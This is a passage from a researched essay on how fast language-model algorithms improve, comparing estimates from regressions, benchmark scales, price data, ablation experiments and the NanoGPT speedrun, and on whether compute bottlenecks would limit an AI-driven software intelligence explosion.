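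Ho and colleagues also divided the credit in a way that does not depend on this extrapolation. They treated the move from an older model to a newer one as a series of separate changes: to the number of parameters, the amount of text, and the efficiency with which the model uses each. The benefit of each change depends on which changes came before it, so they averaged over the possible orders (a technique called Shapley values). By this measure, bigger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement in prediction, and algorithms for 5–40%. The share from algorithms was about a third between a 2012 network and a 2018 transformer, but only 7% between that transformer and GPT-3. Ho has since said that he wouldn't put much weight on this decline, according to *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*.

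They also estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. If training compute grows 5× a year, a new invention of the same size would match about fifteen months of that growth. So the most famous algorithmic discovery in the field looks like a substantial jump, but much too small for the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky had in mind.

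This study covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also put much effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. The resulting gains hardly appear in measurements of next-word prediction.

### Putting many tests on one scale

Tests of practical ability would capture more, but most of them are useful for only a year or two, because at first every model fails and soon every good model gets nearly full marks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. The method resembles chess ratings, which can compare two players who have never met if they have played some of the same opponents. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty. A model should score 50% when the two are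 equal, and more as its ability rises above the difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

They then relate ability to training compute:

ability = k × ln(C) + b

C is training compute, k is the benefit of adding compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from families of models that a developer trained with one recipe at several sizes. Within such a family b stays the same, so any difference in ability should come from compute. The estimate of k was then used to calculate b for every other model and see how fast b rose.

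The average value of k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase in ability from compute would require ln(C) to rise by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, which means multiplying compute by about 6. The central estimate is therefore that algorithms improve 6× a year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1× to 50× a year. Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, because extra compute seems to have helped Llama 3.1 less, so more of the overall improvement is attributed to algorithms. The researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 is different. They also assume that k is constant, which rules out algorithms that work better at larger scale, and they did not have enough data to test that assumption.

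Their estimate is higher, about 9× a year with a range of 3× to 40×, if they track the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones. The 9× figure is a better measure of progress in the best known methods, because a developer can release the most capable model in the world by using mediocre methods and spending ten times as much as everyone else.

The central estimate is that the most capable models would have gained about 0.3 units of ability a year without growth in training compute, compared with the 0.55 they actually gained. By that estimate, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the improvement. Progress might still have slowed to less than half its actual speed if the supply of chips had stopped growing, because researchers also used those chips to find the better algorithms.

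### Catching up with older models

Scher (2025) gives a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Scher chose a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks, then identified the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line fitted through these models gives the rate at which the required compute fell. Scher repeated this for a series of scores, using models from 2023 to 2025. The median rate was 16× a year, while an average that gave more weight to scores with more data was about 60×. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

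Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how such a rate is possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on most tests, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold in a year.

Other comparisons show how the method can go wrong. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45, using roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used a lot of compute for the result it got, but the fitted line at this score treats it as algorithmic progress and implies a gain of 30,000× a year.

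Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, suspected that two such compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, had caused the high result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16×, while the average fell to 44×. Shah accepted that he was wrong about this but still thought the method was unreliable because its results varied so widely. *Rosetta Stone* had used nearly the same method and got a central estimate of 10×, but the results ranged from 2× to 400×, so it included them only in an appendix. Scher replied that the paper's main estimate was hardly more reliable, since it depended on twelve Llama models.

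Shah also gave reasons to expect the method to overstate progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests, and some test questions leak into the training data. Newer models also do more of their reasoning while answering, which shifts some compute from training to inference, and Scher does not count inference compute. Still, Shah agreed with Scher that 3× a year is too low for catching up. He guessed that the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold in the year to September 2026, while Scher guessed twentyfold.

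Matching an existing level of capability with less compute is easier than reaching a new level. The second developer knows that the level can be reached and often has some idea of how. It can also train its model on the first model's outputs, which saves compute but does not help anyone go beyond the first model. Scher therefore presents 16× to 60× as a rate of catching up and makes no claim about how fast algorithms improve the best models.

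The two can differ even when nobody copies anyone. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises the question of whether 2020 algorithms would need a larger increase in compute to match 2024 models than the decrease that 2024 algorithms allow when matching 2020 models. If each new method's gain is the same at every score, the increase and decrease are equal. But method S from the earlier table has a gain of 2 at a score of 55 and 4 at a score of 65, so measuring only the compute S saves at the old level misses the larger gain. Catch-up studies can therefore also understate what algorithms contribute to new models.

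The catch-up rate affects how many people can build a system that was recently available only to a few companies. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a 3× annual gain would reduce this to about 10²⁵ in two years, while a 16× gain would reduce it to about 4×10²³. How much the leading company can improve its best model without more chips depends on the rate for reaching new levels of capability, and the figure of 60× a year is poor evidence about that rate.

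### Falling prices

Algorithmic progress also makes models cheaper to use. Scher reports that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the cost of getting a given benchmark result from a language model fell by 5× to 10× a year for the best models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Algorithms caused only part of this fall. Chips became cheaper, and companies may have cut their profit margins as competition grew. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. The researchers then divided the fall in price by the fall in the cost of hardware. If the price of a given result falls by a factor of 4.8 in a year, while a dollar's worth of chips does 1.5 times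 as much work, algorithms must account for the remaining factor of 3.2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their actual result as 3.22× a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. He notes that it comes from a small set of open models over a short period. He combines it with three estimates from training and gets about 2.5× a year.

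Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of a result, not just the price per token (the small piece of text by which companies charge). The difference matters. Scher found that the price per token at a given level of ability was falling by about 82× a year, but customers save much less than this suggests because models that reason at length use many more tokens for each answer. The small Qwen model described above costs more to run on the tests than the big one it beat, despite a similar price per token.

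These prices reflect inference compute, while the earlier estimates are about training compute, and one can improve without the other. A developer who trains a small model for longer, for example, may spend more on training but less on each answer. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes compares the 3× from falling prices with the nearly 3× from pre-training and a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The first two figures measure different things and the third is a guess, so their agreement is weaker evidence for any one of them than it may seem.

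### How growth divides between compute and algorithms

These rates give different answers to the accounting question of whether most progress came from compute. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows r× a year, the share of algorithms in the growth of effective compute is

ln(r) / (ln(r) + ln(5))

| What the estimate follows | Growth in efficiency per year | Share of algorithms |
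|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3× | 41% |
| The most capable models on the combined scale | 6× | 53% |
| The best algorithms on the combined scale | 9× | 58% |
| Catching up, median | 16× | 63% |
| Catching up, weighted average | 60× | 72% |

Algorithms and compute contribute equally to growth if algorithmic progress is 5× a year. The estimate for pre-training is lower and the later estimates are higher, so someone could cite a serious study for either answer, but the uncertainty interval around every estimate includes 5×. In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He tries to include post-training in this guess. Algorithms would supply 30% of the growth at 2× and 71% at 50×.

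The last two rows are also the least suitable for this calculation. The 5× figure is the growth rate of the largest training runs, so it should be paired with a rate for reaching new levels of ability. Of the other estimates, 6× and 9× are more recent and cover more kinds of ability than 3×, but they rely heavily on three families of models. Some of the increase since the older study could be real, because developers did not train models to reason at length until 2024. Compute and algorithms probably both contributed a lot, but the data is not good enough to show which contributed more.

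### Developers choose how much compute to use

Compute and algorithms have improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. More data might help with that, but it would not solve another problem with the 2024 regression. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) found that problem in Ho and colleagues' assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms in any given year. In reality some are ahead, and a developer can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use.

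Suppose two companies train models in the same year, and one has both better algorithms and ten times as much data. Its model will be better for both reasons. The regression includes the amount of data but not the difference in algorithms, so the whole advantage looks like an effect of data. A researcher who uses this result to explain progress over the years will credit too much of it to growing datasets and too little to algorithms.

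A company with better algorithms may instead be able to beat its rivals with a modest amount of data and see no reason to buy more. Data will then look less useful than it is, and the regression will overstate algorithmic progress. But if companies with better algorithms also use more compute and data, the regression will understate that progress. Whitfill thinks either pattern is plausible.

The estimate may be inflated, because the regression found a β of about 0.04, while experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and vary the amount of data find about 0.37. Ho and colleagues divide the yearly improvement by β to get the rate of algorithmic progress, so a β that is nine times too small would make that rate, which is an exponent, nine times too high. Correcting it would reduce a gain of 3× a year to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13×, and the share of algorithms in the split above would fall from 41%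 to 7%. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass figure, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues thought the difference came from the sizes of the models in their data. Their preferred equation also leaves out L₀, the loss that no amount of training can remove. If a curve levels off towards a minimum, fitting it without that minimum gives a smaller β, so some of the gap may be unrelated to how companies choose their data.

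Whitfill also simulated the problem, using the real dataset sizes and dates but made-up differences between developers. With true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and algorithmic quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, but even a moderate correlation could make the estimate badly wrong in either direction.

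The *Rosetta Stone* paper is less exposed to confounding between compute and algorithms, because it measures the effect of compute within model families that share a training recipe. Its weakness is that it has to apply the result for Llama to other developers' models. A natural experiment would also help, such as a delayed chip delivery that forced a company to train with less compute for reasons unrelated to its algorithms.

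Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that scale-dependent gains like those of method S can also look like a steady supply of new inventions. Finding out how often this happens requires training experiments.

### How much of the gain comes from better data

If a new model needs half as much text as an old one to reach the same loss, developers may have found a better way to learn from text, or better text. Ho and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish the two. All the training estimates above therefore include gains from better data in "algorithmic" progress.

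Better data could account for a large part of measured algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10× a year, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in that time, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. In his Epoch AI post, Ho finds it hard to believe that design changes explain such a factor. He suggests two main explanations: better data, and inventions that help more at large scale. The researcher Beren Millidge has made the strongest case for data. Developers used to train on raw web pages. Now they filter text heavily, choose the mixture carefully and generate new text for the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay a lot for data. Surge AI, which sells training data, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data would also explain why models have recently kept improving while training compute grew little.

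The *Rosetta Stone* estimate is some evidence against this explanation, because it excludes models known to be distilled and still shows a gain of 6× a year. But companies often do not reveal whether they trained a model on another model's outputs, so some distilled models probably remained. Ho is not sure that better data and scale together are enough to explain the measured rates.

Gains from data may also be narrower than the rates imply. Suppose developers collect excellent examples of algebra one year, programming the next and contract law the year after, and each time the compute needed for that skill falls tenfold. Multiplying the three gains gives 1,000×, but the compute needed for any one skill has fallen only tenfold. A new learning method that worked for every subject would be much more relevant to whether AI could suddenly become better at everything.

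### If good data becomes scarce

If much of the progress has come from data, a data shortage could slow AI down even with enough chips and researchers. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the news site Transformer, presents both sides of the argument about how serious this would be.

Developers can make some kinds of data themselves. Checking the answer to a mathematics problem is often easier than finding it, so an AI can attempt many problems and developers can keep the solutions that pass. The same method works for much of programming. In these areas, developers can make up for a shortage of data by using more compute, and by some guesses, data generation takes around 20% of AI companies' compute. Tom Davidson of Forethought also expects AI systems to find learning methods that need much less data. He argues that this must be possible because people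 learn from far less data than AI does, as when a teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks the need for new data would slow an intelligence explosion considerably. Much of what AI researchers and chip engineers know is not written down, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, he suspects that collecting enough material would take months, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use the data would take longer still. He expects these delays to total several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training AI, says his work already depends on a small number of human experts. For one project he needed specialists in attacking AI systems, and good ones are scarce.

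Davidson's argument is strongest for programming and mathematics, where computers can check results quickly, while Reed's is strongest for skills such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. AI research needs both kinds of skill, so easy progress in programming and mathematics would not be enough to automate all of it.

A shortage of data would give people more time, but it would not protect them in all the ways that scarce hardware might. Outsiders can see a data centre more easily than private training data. The shortage could also end suddenly. If companies keep buying chips while they wait for better data, whoever finds a method that needs much less data will have a hardware overhang to run it on.

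## Training experiments that test where efficiency gains come from

Researchers have trouble using regressions on old models to distinguish a new invention from an old one that helps more as training runs grow. They can separate the two in experiments, where they choose both the method and the amount of compute. In the basic experiment, called an ablation, they replace one component of a modern model with its older version, retrain the model and measure how much extra compute it needs to reach the same loss. This gives the component's compute-equivalent gain.

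Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, later revised). The largest Llama 3.1 model has about a hundred thousand times as many parameters. The researchers retuned the learning rate for each version of the transformer, since a component can look bad merely because the settings suit a different one. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

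Most of the gains were small. The biggest, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation earlier in each layer. Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. A better optimiser gave 1.67× and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Changing the schedule for training step size made less than 5% difference.

These gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for every change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gives 21.7×, but the measured efficiency gain was only 7.9×. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which would run worse than a Model T because its other parts don't fit the engine. The test would therefore exaggerate how much engines have improved. But the overlap may be weaker than these numbers suggest. For four changes made since 2017, the separate estimates predict 3.55× and the fitted curves give 1.33×, while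 a direct comparison of two training runs gives 2.7×.

The researchers then included rough estimates from other studies for improvements they could not test well on tiny models. These were 2× for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of the network for each token), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76×. Ho and colleagues' regression had implied 22,000×, which is nearly 300 times as large.

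### Two curves with different slopes

To look for the missing gains, the MIT team trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. They fitted a curve to the best loss each design achieved at each level of compute, starting at 10¹⁶ FLOP and ending not far above 10¹⁷:

L − L₀ = k / C^a

C is training compute, and L₀, the loss that training cannot remove, is set at 1.9. The constant k sets the height of the curve, and the exponent a determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Removing the four post-2017 changes from the transformer gave an exponent of 0.089, so those changes hardly affected the exponent.

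With these exponents, ten times more compute removes 19% of the transformer's remaining loss but 14% of the LSTM's. To match a transformer given ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more. The table applies this rule, starting from the 7.9× gain at a loss of 5.3. One unit of compute in the table is the amount the transformer needs to reach that loss.

| Transformer's compute | Loss it reaches | LSTM compute for the same loss | Transformer's gain |
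|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.30 | 7.9 | 7.9× |
| 10 | 4.64 | 193 | 19× |
| 100 | 4.12 | 4,700 | 47× |
| 1,000 | 3.69 | 115,000 | 115× |

The MIT team reports a 29× gain at a loss of 4.4, which falls between the second and third rows. As with method S in the earlier example, the gain grows only because the training runs get larger.

A newer rule for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text also helps more at large scale. OpenAI researchers published the older rule, often called Kaplan scaling, in 2020. With 100 times more compute, it calls for a model about 29 times bigger and 3.5 times more text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded in their Chinchilla study that both should grow tenfold. The two rules do about equally well at the scales OpenAI had tested, but at larger scales the older one becomes increasingly inefficient by comparison. Later researchers attributed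 the older rule's error partly to the small size of the original experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained under the older rule multiplies efficiency by 352, correcting the rule by another 3.7, and everything else they count by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360×. The first two changes, whose effects depend on the amount of compute, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The regression's 22,000× is 6.5 times their total, and the difference could come from better data, smaller inventions they did not test or errors in the extrapolation.

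Someone training at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained far less from the same inventions, perhaps 20× in total. Ten years of chip improvements at the usual pace would have given them 32×.

### How the choice of baseline changes the rate

Suppose a developer adopts the transformer and never changes its methods, but uses five times more compute each year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to improve by about 87% a year, because the gain in the last column of the table rises with compute. If its compute stops growing, the improvement stops too. The rate of algorithmic progress is zero throughout if the baseline is the developer's first transformer instead of an LSTM.

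*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a similar example with mixture-of-experts transformers. As their training compute grows, their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at 2×.

Historical rates are therefore a risky guide to what a company could do with its present chips. Ho and colleagues' rate of nearly 3× a year comes from a period in which training compute grew about a millionfold. If much of that progress came from running the transformer at larger scales, a company with a fixed supply of chips should expect less than 3× a year from better methods.

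### How far to trust the extrapolation

The MIT team's largest runs used roughly a hundred thousand times less compute than the 2023 models they wanted to explain, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the total. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they did not fix the curves at a measured point, the range was 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the total in every case, so that finding is more robust than the 3,360× estimate.

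The LSTM is another weak point, since nobody would choose a single-layer network for a training run of 10²² FLOP. The researchers used one layer because two-layer versions did worse at every size they tried and an earlier study had found one layer competitive at around 10 million parameters. But a deeper LSTM could outperform the single-layer one at sizes they did not test. They also calculated the LSTM's weight updates over stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in each passage. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling curve.

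A 2021 study of speech also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, but several studies of other designs found that architecture hardly affects the scaling exponent. It is plausible that some gains grow with scale, and there is direct evidence for this at small sizes, but how much they grow at the frontier is still a guess.

These experiments covered only pre-training up to 2023. They did not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from its successes, or any other kind of post-training. The MIT team cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models gave about a tenfold gain in training compute, but with much higher inference costs. The MIT experiments cannot show whether that gain also depends on scale.

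### Sorting advances by whether they need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if compute stopped growing. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if it helps a lot in large runs but does little, or even makes the model worse, in small ones.

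They began with published results for seven well-known advances. The transformer, for instance, needed 3.3×10¹⁸ FLOP to match an English-to-French translation system that had used 7.7×10¹⁹, a gain of over 20×. A comparison using a bigger transformer gave a gain of about 50×. They classified the transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier words. Sparse attention considers only some of those words, and multi-query attention saves memory when the model runs.

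They then tested most of these advances on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each model for 50,000 steps. The gain from an advance is the number of steps the plain model needed to reach a certain loss, divided by the number the model with the advance needed.

| Advance | Their classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
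| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

FlashAttention runs the same calculation faster on a chip. It barely changed the number of steps, but it cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes.

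These results only weakly support the classification, although Sanderson and colleagues count them as evidence for it. The combined gain from the "independent" advances fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so these advances seem to depend on scale too, helping less as the model grows. The "dependent" advances became less harmful but not useful. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both attention changes ended with a lower loss than the plain model, which should give a gain of at least 1 under the paper's formula. If the losses are right, these advances had already started to help at 110 million parameters, and the classification is better supported than the published gains suggest.

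The classification therefore depends mainly on the older literature, where it is hard to isolate the effect of one change. The high estimate of 11× for mixture-of-experts comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1, two models that also differed in data, chips and many other methods. The MIT team estimates that the same design gives at most a 2× gain and treats that gain as constant.

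Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, writes in the post *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances may account for about 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of the study's literature estimates give about 88%. This matches the MIT figure partly by luck, since the two teams counted different changes and disagree about mixture-of-experts. But the transformer is the largest item on both lists, and both teams found that the improvements they could confirm on small models were modest.

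### The race to train GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives a longer record of what people can achieve on fixed hardware. Contributors try to train a language model comparable to the smallest GPT-2 from 2019 as fast as possible. They must use eight H100 chips and a set collection of web text, and reach a loss of 3.28, but they can change almost anything else about the training. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counts 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. These cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold improvement. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a further record of 81.2 seconds.

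Contributors made training 15× faster in about eight months, then just over 2× faster in the next sixteen. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, they reached three minutes by January 2025, and the record stayed near that level until July. The early progress was fast mostly because contributors were catching up with what other researchers already knew. In an earlier note covering the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that techniques copied directly from existing papers and software made training 6.7× faster, adapted techniques gave another 3×, and ideas that originated in the competition gave 1.6×.

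People also quote a much bigger number for GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This is probably an estimate by Whitfill, a co-author of the paper, which METR gives as 707× on fixed hardware. Even on fixed hardware, some of the gain came from software that gets more operations per second out of the same chip, for instance by using less precise arithmetic. METR reports that the number of operations needed fell by 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which compounds to between 27× and 41× over seven years. Better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of about 20. Gains of this kind are limited, because a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

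The cost of training GPT-2 has fallen by a similar factor, but for different reasons. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, that the cost fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026, a factor of about 600. OpenAI had used 32 of Google's chips for a week, while Karpathy used eight H100s for three hours. Computing power per dollar rose roughly tenfold between those generations of chips, so everything else accounts for the remaining factor of about 60.

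One of the MIT researchers compared the speedrun with the team's experiments in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The speedrun implies that efficiency rose 1.61× a year from 2019 to 2026, and the MIT curves imply 1.58× a year from 2012 to 2023 for models of about that size. The two agree less closely over the years they share, 2019 to 2023, when the MIT curves give a total gain of 2.85× and the speedrun rate gives 6.77×. The speedrun also keeps the training text fixed, so its rate leaves out gains from better data and better use of it. Including them would raise the rate to about 2.2× a year, though this estimate relies on incomplete information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

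The speedrun's improvements worked about as well on a model with 1.5 billion parameters as on the small one, and none clearly depended on scale. Some may help little outside the competition, because contributors tune their methods to one model and one target. The competition's founder has also said that certain tricks probably will not scale. But developers later used Muon, an optimiser from the third record, to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

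### What a small group could do

Muon shows that people can discover a valuable method without much hardware. The MIT team needed only three days on eight V100s, chips from 2017, to run the final experiments that showed the transformer's steeper curve. Two leading speedrun contributors told METR that they had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing, and one said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Ideas that look useless until someone tests them at large scale may take more hardware to discover, since speedrun contributors would never find them.

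Using a discovery to build a leading model is much harder. At full speed, eight H100s could perform about 2×10²² FLOP in a month. That is slightly more than the MIT team's figure for a notable model in 2023, so small groups do eventually benefit from scale-dependent methods as chips become cheaper. But xAI used about 24,000 times as much compute for Grok 4. If the group kept the same hardware, it would need over 20 years to make up that difference with methods that improved by 1.6× a year, or about nine years at 3× a year. Even DeepSeek-V3, which is known for its efficient training, took 2.8 million chip-hours to train in full, or 40 years on eight chips.

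These results make it less likely that a small group will suddenly overtake everyone else by improving language models in the ways researchers have so far. The experiments do not test the kind of algorithm Byrnes expects, because researchers can run them only on methods that already exist.

Scale-dependent gains are less reassuring about companies that already own large data centres. By the MIT estimates, the transformer improved efficiency by about 77× at the compute levels of 2017, when Google researchers introduced it. If nobody had thought of it until 2023, but compute had still grown as it did, its first users would have gained at least 350× at once. When a method's advantage grows with compute, the jump is bigger the later the method arrives, and whoever has the most chips gets the biggest jump.

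## Whether algorithm research itself needs more compute

The NanoGPT contributors could test an idea in a few minutes, but a leading company needs methods that still work in far larger training runs, and testing at that size takes far more compute. If AI systems learned to do everything the company's researchers do, the company would have almost unlimited research labour. Even if it could not get more chips, research would go faster at first, because the company could plan experiments more carefully and drop bad ones sooner. People disagree about whether research would soon reach a maximum speed, with millions of AI researchers waiting for the results of the same few experiments.

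### A formula for the maximum speed

Economists often use this formula to describe how two inputs combine:

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic research, L is research labour and K is experimental compute, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The weight on labour is α, so at today's values, 1% more labour raises the pace by α%. The constant ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other, and it determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

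If ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below 0 (σ below 1), the inputs are complements. L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace approaches a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ) × K. The table shows the pace for three values of ρ when α is 0.5 and compute stays at 1.

| Research labour | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
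| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6× | 10× |
| 1,000× | 4.9× | 10× | 32× |
| 100,000× | 5.5× | 20× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | No ceiling |

The columns differ little in the first row, so a company that had just started using AI researchers could not tell from its early gains where its ceiling was. Progress could still be fast with a ceiling. At 5.7× today's pace, a company would do a year's research in about nine weeks, and at 32× in eleven days, although each further discovery might take more research than the last.

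Researchers at Epoch AI used the formula to argue against a software intelligence explosion. They cited an estimate that σ is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which makes ρ about −0.4. With a value like that, they argued, an acceleration driven by software alone would die out before efficiency improved tenfold. Tom Davidson replied in a research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling anywhere from about 2× to 100×.

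The ceiling also depends on α. Davidson uses 0.5, reasoning that companies wouldn't spend so much on both researchers and chips if either were close to useless at the margin. But Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget well, each input's weight should equal its share of spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, put compute's share of OpenAI's research spending at roughly two-thirds. With that weight on compute, the ceiling falls from 32× to 7.6× if ρ is −0.2, and from 5.7× to 2.8× if ρ is −0.4. Changing α in this way matters about as much as changing ρ from −0.2 to −0.4.

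### An estimate from four AI companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from AI companies themselves. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can, in which case

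ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages. If σ is 1, the company will use twice as much compute per employee and divide its budget as before. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and if σ is 0.5, only 1.4 times as much.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies' compute per employee rose by a larger factor than its relative price fell. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is therefore 2.58, which implies that labour is a good substitute for compute.

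Their second version changes the input from compute to "frontier experiments". They divide a company's research compute by the compute it uses for training, which gives the number of full-sized test runs it could run. Chips have become cheaper, but training runs have grown so much that each full-sized test now costs more. If labour were a good substitute for these tests, companies should have shifted their budgets towards staff. They did the opposite, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

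Whitfill and Wu also give standard errors that allow for guesswork in the data. These imply 95% intervals of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of 1, so random error is unlikely to explain the contradiction. The answer changes because the first version assumes that researchers need a quantity of compute, while the second assumes that they need a number of experiments whose size keeps pace with the best models.

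### How good the data is

Staff counts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Wages come from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

Research compute is the least reliable variable because the companies do not publish it. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that research used about nine times as much compute as the final training runs. A wrong ratio would not affect the result if it were wrong by the same factor for every company and year, but nobody knows whether this is the case.

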